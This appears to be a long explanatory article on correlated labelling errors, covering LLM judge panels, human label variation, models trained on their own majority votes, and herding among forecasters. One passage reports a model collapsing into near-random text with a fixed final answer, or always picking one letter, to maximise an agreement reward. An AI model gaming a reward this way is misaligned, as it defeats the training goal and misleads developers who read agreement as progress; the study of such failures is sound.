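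Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 models on the images that had a clear corrected label. NASNet, a large model, ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned to predict the labelers' systematic mistakes, as we would expect from the algebra of squared error. But some of the reversal may be an artifact. The search for errors in ImageNet used ResNet-50's predictions, an approach that favors models with similar predictions, and ResNet-18 is closely related to ResNet-50. Across the whole test set, correcting the labels barely changed the rankings.

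### Panels of language models

Developers who replace human annotators or judges with language models often combine several models from different companies, hoping the models will make different mistakes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven companies on four tests of 1,000 items each. In three of them, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, the models judged how one sentence relates to another, and 100 people had labeled every item. In the fourth, RewardBench, the models picked the better of two answers, and the correct choices were fixed. The last column of the table shows what a majority vote would have achieved if judges with the same individual error rates had erred independently.

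| Test | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best single judge | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The judges' errors on MNLI had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the effective-number formula the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. On the first three tests, a judge is counted as wrong when it disagrees with most of the 100 people, which may not be a real error on an ambiguous item. But the judges' errors were just as correlated on RewardBench, where this objection applies less.

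The Dawid–Skene method did worse than majority voting on MNLI and slightly better on AlphaNLI. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013), an earlier theoretical paper, noted that the method is sensitive to wrong assumptions, whereas majority voting is robust to them.

Choosing models from different companies helped surprisingly little. The three pairs with the most similar errors in Kohli's panel all came from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale, comparing 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than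 others, to people as well as to models. More accurate models had more similar errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports this trend.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 RewardBench pairs. They were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three count as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models count as 3.75 on the same pairs. The three strong models were still much better labelers. Their majority vote was right 93% of the time, against 60% for the ten weak judges (counting ties as wrong). The effective number measures how much combining the judges adds to what each provides alone, so a panel of poor judges can have a high one.

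Correlated errors also make comparisons between AI systems look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 items with ten votes each and tested whether the votes favored one set of answers over another. The result was statistically significant in 79% of samples when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when they counted each item once.

Panels can still be worth using. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt. Together they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, yet the panel beat every single combination. Where Kohli's best single judge beat the panel, a developer would still have needed known answers to identify that judge.

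*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) instead models the dependence, adding a term for each pair of judges that captures how often they vote together. In an invented example with three judges, a method that uses each judge's true error rates but assumes independence gives a label a 97% probability, when the correct figure is 4%. With six language models as judges, the paper's method was more accurate than a weighted majority vote at judging whether a passage answers a question (90% against 82%), spotting toxic comments (79% against 72%) and spotting false summaries (68% against 61%).

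These large gains required no known answers, but they depend on the judges' errors being detectable in the pattern of votes. In the example of the four misled annotators, the votes fit the independence assumption perfectly, so the extra terms would have nothing to correct. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against a small set of trusted labels, as Snow and colleagues did with human annotators.

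### Three reasons for disagreement

The methods so far treat disagreement as error. Some of it is carelessness, as when an annotator misreads a comment or clicks the wrong button. These mistakes are mostly independent between people, so adding annotators and weighting them by reliability works well against them.

Other items have a true answer that is hard to see, such as a faint tumor on an X-ray. Difficulty makes annotators err on the same items even when they share no misconception. Suppose annotators are right 95% of the time on easy items and 60% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Two annotators are then both wrong on 8.1% of items, compared with 5.1% if each had a 22.5% error rate on every item. The Dawid–Skene method has no term for item difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an alternative called GLAD, which estimates one ability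 score for each annotator and one difficulty score for each item.

But difficulty seems to explain little of the dependence among language models. Kohli measured an item's difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed about it, and this explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall on MNLI, or 14% with a finer measure. Neither measure would identify an item as hard if everyone were confidently wrong about it. For a hard item with a true answer, the best remedy is usually better evidence, such as a biopsy for the tumor.

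Some questions have no single true answer. Whether "a musician is entertaining an audience" follows from "a man is playing guitar on a stage" depends on whether the reader allows for the man rehearsing, and careful readers can differ. Whether a joke is offensive depends even more on who hears it. Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that researchers too often treat such differences as noise to remove. The Dawid–Skene method would make matters worse here by giving low weight to people merely for being in the minority.

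The alternative is to keep the spread of answers. If 60 of 100 annotators find a joke offensive, the label becomes 0.60 instead of "offensive". By the earlier result on squared error, a model trained on such labels learns to predict the share of people who would object. A majority label would erase the difference between a joke that offends 51 people and one that offends 99. For their toxicity test, Balasubramanian and colleagues selected equal numbers of comments from each quarter of the scale, from those almost no annotator called toxic to those almost everyone did, and then labeled a comment toxic if at least half had called it that. For half of the comments, therefore, at least a quarter of annotators disagreed with the "true" label.

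For these questions, unlike the one about the SpaceX launch, the target is what people think, so the spread of their answers is not a proxy for anything else.

Keeping the full spread of labels also keeps annotators' careless errors. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate these errors from legitimate variation. Annotators gave a reason for each label they chose, then judged whether each reason supported its label. The dataset covers 500 items from MNLI and has 1,933 explanations, with four judgments on each. A rare label counts as legitimate variation if it has a sound reason, and as an error if it has no valid one. The process is slow, but GPT-4, the best automatic method tested, was worse than people at finding the errors.

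*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical model that divides the variation in labels into the difficulty of the item, the annotator's bias, momentary noise, and how the item relates to the particular annotator. The model also includes a test of whether a task fits better with one truth for everyone or a separate truth for each annotator.

Measuring the spread of opinion accurately takes many annotators. If 60% of a population finds a joke offensive, the share in a random sample of five people has a standard error of 22 percentage points. With 100 people, it is still about 5 points. A larger sample also doesn't help if the annotators don't represent the population. If they are mostly young and from one country, the model will learn what offends young people in that country.

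## When wrong labels cancel out in training and when they do not

A model trained on labels that contain errors does not always learn the errors. Some of the best evidence on this comes from an unusual kind of consensus label that involves no people, in which a model answers a question many times and then trains on its own most common answer. Researchers mostly test this method on mathematics problems with known answers, so they can compare it directly with training on true labels.

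### Training a model on its own majority

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced this method under the name test-time reinforcement learning. For each question, it works as follows:

1. The model answers the question 64 times.
2. The most common final answer becomes the label.
3. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. GRPO updates the model using 32 of the answers, and the updated model supplies the votes the next time the question comes up.

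The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results. This training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the method did almost as well as training directly on the true answers to the same problems.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared results across several papers by dividing the improvement from majority-vote training by the improvement from true-label training. In one experiment, a model started at 60.9% and reached 72.8% with majority votes and 73.1% with true labels, so majority-vote training produced 98% of the gain from true labels. In four experiments from *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), the share ranged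 from about 55% to 100%.

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on its own majority answers to MATH-500 problems, the share of problems on which its majority answer was right rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. This is puzzling because the vote contains no information from outside the model. If the model's most common answer to a question is wrong, training reinforces it. We might expect the model to learn to give its most common answer every time, without changing what that answer is.

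Zuo and colleagues offer a partial explanation, which they call a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose the true answer is 7, and ten attempts produce three 5s, one 7 and six other numbers, all different. The label is 5, which is wrong, but the six other answers correctly get a reward of 0. Only the three 5s and the 7 get the wrong reward.

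However, the 92% figure does not by itself explain why the model improves. In this example, 60% of the rewards are right, but training still pushes the model toward 5 and away from 7. To explain the improvement, we have to look at more than one question at a time.

### Many questions, one update

A training step uses many questions to make a single change to the model's weights, and the model uses those same weights to answer every question. If question i by itself would change the weights by g_i, a step on B questions changes them by g_1 + g_2 + … + g_B.

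Wilson and colleagues found that when a training step used 64 to 128 questions, each question contributed less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, and the other questions supplied the rest. They also analyzed questions from the first training step of Qwen3-4B-Base, which used 256 questions, and found 76 where the majority answer was wrong. They estimated that the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of those 76.

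A wrong label therefore does little harm by itself. The danger is that many wrong labels push the weights in the same direction. To see when this happens, take B vectors with a root-mean-square length of s, and suppose that the products between different vectors average ρs². The algebra for correlated judges, with questions in place of judges, then gives

‖v_1 + … + v_B‖² = Bs²[1 + (B − 1)ρ]

When ρ is zero, the vectors mostly cancel, so the length of their sum grows only with the square root of B, but when ρ is positive, the length eventually grows in proportion to B.

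The updates from true labels do have a common direction, presumably because the skills that solve one problem help with others. Now suppose a share w of the questions have wrong labels. Each wrong label adds an error to the update. The part of the error that is parallel to the true-label update only makes the step longer or shorter, so consider the part at right angles to it. Let R be the length of the combined sideways error divided by the length of the true-label update. Applying the formula to both gives

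R² = w × (s_e²/s_g²) × [1 + (wB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

where s_e and ρ_e describe the errors, and s_g and ρ_g describe the true-label updates. If the errors have no common direction (ρ_e = 0), R shrinks toward zero as the number of questions grows, however many labels are wrong. If they do have one, R approaches w(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g), and no batch size takes it below that floor.

The table shows how far the update would turn from the right direction if 40% of labels were wrong. It assumes that the errors are as large as the true updates and that ρ_g is 0.02, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B-Base. In the last column, ρ_e is also 0.02.

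| Questions in the update | Independent errors | Errors with a common direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30° | 31° |
| 250 | 15° | 24° |
| 2,500 | 5° | 22° |
| Limit | 0° | 22° |

With ten questions, the two kinds of error are almost impossible to tell apart. With thousands, independent errors nearly disappear and the others remain.

### Random flips and flips by a rule

Random mistakes are the simplest case of independent errors. Suppose someone flips each reward with probability e, turning a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1. An answer whose true reward is r then has an expected reward of

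(1 − e)r + e(1 − r) = e + (1 − 2e)r

Training uses the difference between each reward and the group's average, so the constant e drops out. What remains is (1 − 2e) times the true difference. The update is a weighted sum with these differences as the weights, so the expected update is also (1 − 2e) times the true-label update. (This is exact only if training skips GRPO's division by the spread of the rewards.)

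If 30% of rewards are flipped, the expected update points in the same direction but is only 40% as long as it would be with no flips, much as if the developer had chosen a lower learning rate. If the noise stays the same size, training needs about six times as many questions to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio. When 50% of rewards are flipped, the expected update is zero, and above 50% it points in the opposite direction.

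Wilson and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base by flipping rewards either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. They estimated the cosine between the update from the flipped rewards and the update from the true labels. The cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

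| Rewards flipped | At random | By the rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Flipping 10% of the rewards by the rule turned the update by about 39 degrees, while flipping 30% at random did not measurably turn it. The rule did so much damage because it pushed the model toward shorter answers on every question.

### How close majority votes come to true labels

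The errors in majority votes resembled the random flips. Wilson and colleagues studied five models from the Qwen and Llama families, and computed the updates that majority votes and true labels would produce from the same set of answers. Two true-label updates differ when they come from different questions, so the researchers split the questions into halves and used the similarity between the two halves' true-label updates as the benchmark. The last column shows the estimated cosine after removing the noise from the choice of questions.

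| Model | Two true-label updates | Majority-vote and true-label updates | Without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 |

These comparisons leave out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, because true labels produce no update on them. Majority voting often does produce an update, and when every answer is wrong, that update can only reinforce a wrong answer. Including these questions for Qwen3-4B-Base left the estimated cosine near 1, at 0.985, but raised the sideways error in the batch from 43% to 75% of the length of the true-label update. The errors still seemed independent, but there were more of them to average out.

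A reward model trained on human preferences did slightly worse than the majority vote, with a cosine of 0.982, a turn of about 11 degrees. The turn is small but too large to be due to chance. Wilson and colleagues attribute it to the reward model scoring certain kinds of answer higher on every question, including confident answers. Rewarding length alone gave a cosine of −0.415.

Similar updates at each step did not lead to equally good models. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with majority-vote labels and once with true labels, using the same questions in the same order. After 20 steps, the accuracy of its majority answer on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote labels and to 84.5% with true labels. The difference was much smaller for single answers, where accuracy rose by 23.7 percentage points with majority-vote labels and 26.2 with true labels. Majority-vote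 training mostly made the model better at giving, on the first try, an answer it would already have reached by voting.

Majority-vote training did correct some wrong majorities, though. Of 66 difficult test problems on which the majority answer was originally wrong, 13 had a correct majority after training. That is about 20%, compared with the 7% expected from sampling the original model again. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from what it learned from other problems.

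Doubling the number of questions per step did not close the gap with true labels. This may be because errors in different steps were slightly aligned, so they could add up over a long run even if each was too small to matter in its own step. Their average cosine was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for true-label updates.

### When the majority reinforces itself

Longer runs have ended much worse. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority answers to problems from DAPO, a set of about 17,400. For the first 400 to 600 steps, its accuracy on other tests rose about as fast as with true labels. Accuracy then collapsed just as the reward for agreement jumped. The model had begun writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earns the maximum reward, since identical answers always match the majority.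 The errors do not cancel, because every question pushes the model the same way.

Collapse can also happen one question at a time. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, and each update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by 1.5. After three updates, the model gives the wrong answer 69% of the time and the right one 15%. The vote looks more decisive after each update, but the model has learned nothing about the question. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, prove for a simplified model of training on one question that, without enough exploration, the answer with the largest initial share almost always wins. Exploration means any term that rewards variety. It can keep the right answer among the samples, but if it treats all answers alike, it can't make the right answer the most common.

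Sampling more answers prevents only some wrong labels. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two reasons for a wrong label. The model's most likely answer may be right but lose the vote by chance, which happens less often with more samples. If the most likely answer is wrong, more samples make the wrong label more certain, as in Condorcet's theorem when voters are right less than half the time.

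Their clearest example is a run of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The labels were almost all wrong throughout. Agreement among the model's answers still rose to nearly 100%, while accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The drop in accuracy was small, but anyone who took agreement as a sign of progress would have thought the training was going well.

### How both results can hold

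The starting point seems to explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues ran the original majority-vote method on AIME 2025 with five models:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.3% | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.8% | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 8.0% | 15.2% |

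When a model almost never finds the right answer, the update from true labels is very weak, so there is hardly any signal for the errors to cancel against, even if they are independent. A model that starts out better can still get worse with training. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on a set of mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. One possible reason is that a model can reach perfect agreement on such a test by always choosing the same letter.

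Repetition also affects whether wrong labels cancel out. An error specific to one question cancels against errors on other questions, but not against itself when the same question returns with the same wrong label. Wilson and colleagues used 256 questions per step from a set of 29,000, and their run ended before the model could have gone through the whole set. Wang and colleagues used 24 of the same 30 questions at each step and went through them 240 times. Each question also has more influence over its own answers in small batches. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Wilson and colleagues put this influence at 26% with 16 questions per step and 0.8% with 64.

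Repetition cannot explain the collapse on DAPO, which began before the model had seen every problem once. The likelier cause is that the model slowly developed a habit that is rewarded on every question. Wilson and colleagues' run may have been too short to show this, since it stopped after 26 steps. They report that the randomness of the model's output rose sharply after step 15, but they did not analyze why. They found that majority votes and true labels push a model in nearly the same direction at the points they measured, but this does not mean the votes will remain a good guide once the model has changed in response to them.

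### Breaking the loop

The simplest safeguard is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues suggest tracking accuracy on a small set of problems with true labels and using the checkpoint where that accuracy was highest.

Another approach is to give no label when the vote is weak. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads by more than 12.5 percentage points. It also penalizes answers that are both rare and generated with above-average uncertainty. On AIME 2025, this raised Qwen2.5-3B to 8.4%, compared with 2.6% for ordinary majority-vote training. Both parts were necessary, as accuracy was only 1.2% without the penalties. On physics-based problems, where the same model's answers were widely scattered, the method did slightly worse than ordinary voting (29.5% against 31.6%), apparently because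 it withheld labels so often that the model had too little to learn from. A threshold on agreement also can't catch a wrong answer that wins by a wide margin. Late in the AIME 2025 collapse, nearly every wrong label would have passed the threshold.

A developer could instead take the labels from something other than the model in training, so that the model can't change them. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes this approach and reports more stable training. But fixed labels can weaken the training signal. Wilson and colleagues used the original model's votes to label a later model's answers. These labels were nearly as accurate as the later model's own votes, but they delivered only 63% of the true-label update, compared with 98% for the later model's votes.

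The most direct remedy is to use evidence from outside the vote. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) had a second model translate each solution into a short program and run it. In their main setup, an answer that passed this check counted as five votes. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, accuracy was 20.8%, compared with 15.8% for plain voting. The checker was right only about 73% of the time, so giving extra votes to answers that passed worked better than discarding the rest.

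The difference was larger on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Plain majority voting lowered a model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while checking the answers with a logic solver raised it to 78.5%. Labels made with the solver depend partly on a check of correctness, not only on consensus. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of such methods, likewise conclude that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

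### What this implies for human labels

All of these experiments used models' votes, mostly on mathematics, so applying the results to human labels is an inference. But the algebra does not depend on who made the mistakes, and it suggests that the pattern of errors can matter more than their rate. A dataset in which 30% of the labels are wrong at random could train a better model than one in which 10% are wrong because the annotators all favor the same kind of answer, so a developer who measured only the labels' accuracy could choose the worse dataset.

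Popular misconceptions are especially harmful because adding annotators does not remove them and one misconception often affects many questions. If people believe that AI progress will be slow, their forecasts of test scores, revenue and task length will all tend to be too low, and a model trained on those forecasts can make the same error on questions it has never seen. A mistaken belief about a single fact should cause fewer errors on other questions, but a model that sees that question often enough will still learn the wrong answer.

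Random errors can also do harm. They leave the direction of the update intact in the experiments above, where the aim is to make right answers more likely than wrong ones, but a forecasting model has to get the probability itself right. If a share e of yes-or-no labels are flipped at random, a model trained with squared error learns e + (1 − 2e)p instead of the true probability p. With 10% of labels flipped, it would output 82% when the true probability is 90%, and 66% when it is 70%. A developer who knows e can reverse the formula to recover p. Correcting a shared misconception is harder because the developer first has to find out which labels it affected.

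## How forecasters come to copy one another

People can share an error because they rely on the same sources or on one another. Forecasters usually know what others have predicted before they make their own forecasts, and if some of them copy, the consensus contains less information than the same number of independent forecasts would. Some copying comes from sensible people trying to be accurate, and rewards for something other than accuracy lead to more of it.

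### What counts as herding

Suppose the crowd puts the probability of the SpaceX launch at 0.60, while a forecaster's own research points to 0.80. The crowd's figure is also evidence, since other people know things this forecaster doesn't. Suppose combining the two correctly gives 0.70. A forecaster who reports 0.70 is deferring to the crowd justifiably. One who reports 0.62 is herding, which means moving a forecast closer to other people's forecasts than those people's information justifies.

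Let x be the outcome, s a forecaster's own evidence, and R the other forecasters' reports, whose average is c. The justified forecast is E[x | s, R], and a forecaster herds by reporting a number closer to c than the justified forecast is. Forecasters can also agree without seeing one another's reports, as when ten people all say 0.60 after reading the same article.

Published forecasts alone rarely show which of these happened. Newspapers often take forecasts that vary less than the results as a sign of herding. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out in *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006) that honest forecasts always vary less than results, because forecasters know only part of what will determine the result.

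Forecast errors give a better test. If a forecaster's high forecasts tended to be too high, lowering them would improve them, so an honest forecast is uncorrelated with its error. When forecasters shade their numbers toward the consensus, their high forecasts tend to be too low and their low ones too high. Exaggerating their differences from the consensus produces the opposite pattern. The test needs known outcomes, as do most of the remedies for shared errors so far.

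### Information cascades

Deference can spoil a consensus even when everyone defers exactly as much as the evidence justifies. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people who choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one, and each person also has a private clue, all equally reliable. The clues of 99 people favor B, but the person whose clue favors A chooses first. The second person's clue and the first person's cancel out, so the second person also chooses A because of the 51% chance. That choice would have been the same whatever the second person's clue was, so it gives the third person no new information, and everyone ends up choosing A for the same reason.

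The first person has a clue for A and goes there. The second person's clue for B cancels out the first person's clue, which leaves the 51% to 49% odds in favor of A, so the second person goes to A as well. Since the second person would have gone to A with either clue, the third person learns nothing from that choice and faces the same decision. All 100 people end up at A, although their clues together make it practically certain that B is better.

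An informational cascade starts when a person's best choice is to follow the people who chose earlier, whatever the person's own information (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*). Economists often call this herding too, although people in a cascade copy others only as far as the information justifies.

Their model applies easily to the launch question. Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and each forecaster has a private clue that is right 60% of the time. Forecasters answer in turn, seeing the earlier answers but not the clues behind them, and toss a coin if the evidence is balanced. The true answer is yes, but the first two clues are wrong:

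| Forecaster | Private clue | Probability of yes, given the clue and earlier answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 40% | no |
| 2 | no | 31% | no |
| 3 | yes | 47% | no |
| 4 to 11 | yes | 47% | no |

The first "no" multiplies the odds of no by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The second multiplies them by only 1.14, because a forecaster with a "yes" clue would have tossed a coin and might have said "no" anyway. If the third forecaster's own clue is "yes", it divides the odds by 1.5, which still leaves no slightly ahead, so the third forecaster says "no" whatever the clue. Later forecasters therefore learn nothing from that answer, and they make the same calculation and say "no" too.

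Nine of the eleven clues point to yes, and anyone who could see them all would put the probability of yes at 94%. Yet all eleven answers are no. A developer who treated the answers as independent votes would be 99% sure of no, although the answers justify only 63% confidence.

If each clue is right with probability p, the probability that the group eventually settles on the right answer is

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

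If each forecaster's own clue is right 60% of the time, a group whose members see earlier answers settles on the right one 63% of the time, barely better than one forecaster alone. A majority vote of 101 independent forecasters with equally accurate clues would be right about 98% of the time. Better clues help, but even when each is right 70% of the time, the group still settles on the wrong answer a quarter of the time. Cascades, in which forecasters copy earlier answers whatever their own clues suggest, also start quickly. The chance that none has begun after ten people is below 0.1%.

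One public report as reliable as a single clue would be enough to break the cascade, because the next forecaster with a "yes" clue would then say yes. Letting people state probabilities would also prevent this cascade, because others could infer each forecaster's clue from the number. The second forecaster, for example, would say 31%, but would have said 50% with a "yes" clue. The third would say 40%, the fourth 50% and the fifth 60%. Yes-or-no labels are therefore riskier than probabilities when annotators give them one after another and can see earlier labels.

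Banerjee proposes stopping the first few people from seeing anyone else's choice. Those people lose some accuracy because they can't learn from others, but everyone after them gains independent evidence.

### Copying in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). An experimenter secretly chose one of two urns, one with two thirds light balls and the other with two thirds dark. Six people then took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back, and announcing which urn they thought it came from, with $2 for a correct answer. If the first two people named the light urn, a third who drew a dark ball should still have named the light urn, because the odds were 2 to 1 in its favor. Cascades formed in about 70% of the rounds where the early answers made one possible, and some of them settled on the wrong urn.

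But people copy less readily than the theory predicts. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010), Weizsäcker combined the data from 13 such experiments and looked at cases where following others would have paid better than following one's own clue. Participants earned 53% of the possible payoff in those cases, only slightly more than random choices would have earned. They gave their own clues too much weight, a mistake that lowers a person's own earnings but helps everyone later in the line.

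In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, to estimate numerical facts such as Switzerland's population density, and paid them for answers close to the truth. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average for some questions, every individual estimate for others, and no one else's answers for the rest.

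When students saw the others' answers, their estimates converged and they grew more confident, but the group's average did not become noticeably more accurate. The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the estimates, so the average individual error must have fallen by about as much as the diversity did. Seeing the others' answers therefore helped the typical student, as justified deference should. But anyone who used the narrow spread as a measure of certainty would have been misled.

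### Protecting a reputation

Unlike the students and the urn players, managers have reason to care how they look. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their standing in the labor market may imitate other managers' investments and ignore valuable information of their own. Their model assumes that able managers all have information about the same truth, while poor ones have only noise, so agreeing with others looks like a sign of ability. Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains in *Reputational Herding* that when an investment fails for reasons nobody could have predicted, a manager who made the same choice as everyone else can share the blame.

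In a later comment on that paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that managers in the model would herd even without the assumption that able people see the same things. Their 2006 paper shows that a forecaster can have a reason to report a forecast that differs from what they believe, even when there are no other forecasters.

Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2% next year, and a forecaster has private evidence that points to 6%. If the two sources are equally reliable, the honest forecast is halfway between them, at 4%. Clients who trust the forecaster to be honest can infer from the 4% that the private evidence pointed to 6%. When the growth figure comes out, they will judge the forecaster by how close it is to 6%.

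The forecaster's private evidence pointed to growth of 6%, but the forecaster expects 4%, and so expects the evidence to look inaccurate. Evidence pointing to exactly 4% would look better. The forecaster can appear to have had such evidence by announcing 3%, which is what someone who had it would honestly forecast. The announced forecast then gives the private evidence a weight of 1/4 instead of the 1/2 it should have.

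This works only on clients who take the forecasts at face value. Once clients understand the incentive, the forecaster can, in equilibrium, credibly communicate the direction of the private evidence but not its strength. Forecasts then no longer lean toward 2% on average, but they are less precise than honest ones. A developer could easily correct a constant lean of known size, but can't recover the lost detail by averaging the forecasts.

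### Payment for matching others

Some forecasters are paid directly for agreement. Morris and Shin analyzed this incentive in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), with a model in which people want to be close both to the truth and to one another. Everyone sees the same public report y, and each person i also sees a private clue x_i. Let r be the share of the reward that depends on matching others. The best forecast for person i is then

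f_i = (1 − r) × (best estimate of the truth) + r × (best estimate of the average forecast)

Suppose the public report and the private clues are equally precise, so that the best estimate of the truth gives each a weight of 1/2. If everyone else gives their private clue a weight of k, the average forecast in a large group is k times the truth plus (1 − k) times the public report. Substituting this into the equation shows that the best weight for person i to put on x_i is

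½ × [(1 − r) + rk]

With r = 0.8, the best response to honest people (k = 0.50) is a weight of 0.30. But if everyone uses 0.30, the best response falls to 0.22, and if everyone uses 0.22, it falls to about 0.19. The weights settle at k = (1 − r)/(2 − r), or 1/6, where each person's choice is the best response to everyone else's. People rely on the public report because it is the best guide to what others will say.

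The table shows the effect in a large group. Disagreement here is the variance of the forecasts, and the last two columns are in units of a single clue's error variance.

| Share of reward for matching | Weight on private clue | Disagreement | Squared error of the average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.91 |

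When the share of the reward given for matching other forecasters rises from zero to 80%, disagreement falls by a factor of nine, which makes the group look more certain, but the squared error of its average forecast nearly triples.

Publishing an imprecise report can make forecasts less accurate. Suppose the public report is a tenth as precise as each forecaster's private clue. If forecasters care only about accuracy, the report lowers the expected squared error of an individual forecast by about 9%. If 80% of their reward is for matching one another, it raises that error by 56% compared with having no report, because everyone gives it too much weight.

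Employers who screen annotators by their agreement with other annotators create the same kind of incentive. Annotators then report whatever answer they expect most people to give. An annotator who notices something unusual about an item does better not to mention it, unless the others are likely to notice it too.

### Contests and exaggeration

Some rewards push forecasts away from the consensus. In a contest where only the closest forecast wins, a forecaster who matches the consensus has to share any prize. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) models the expected prize as the probability that a forecast is exactly right, divided by the number of rivals who would also be exactly right in that case. Moving away from the consensus lowers the chance of winning but raises the value of a win. When public and private information are equally precise,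 forecasters in the model's solution give their private information a weight of about 0.62.

The growth example, with a public expectation of 2% and private evidence of 6%, shows how much the reward can matter:

| Reward for | Weight on private evidence | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 4.0% |
| Seeming well informed, to trusting clients | 0.25 | 3.0% |
| Matching others (80%) and accuracy (20%) | 0.17 | 2.7% |
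| Being the closest of many contestants | 0.62 | 4.5% |

Most professionals face a mix of these incentives. Marinovic and colleagues find that when reputation and competition both matter, honest forecasting is the best strategy only if their effects cancel exactly.

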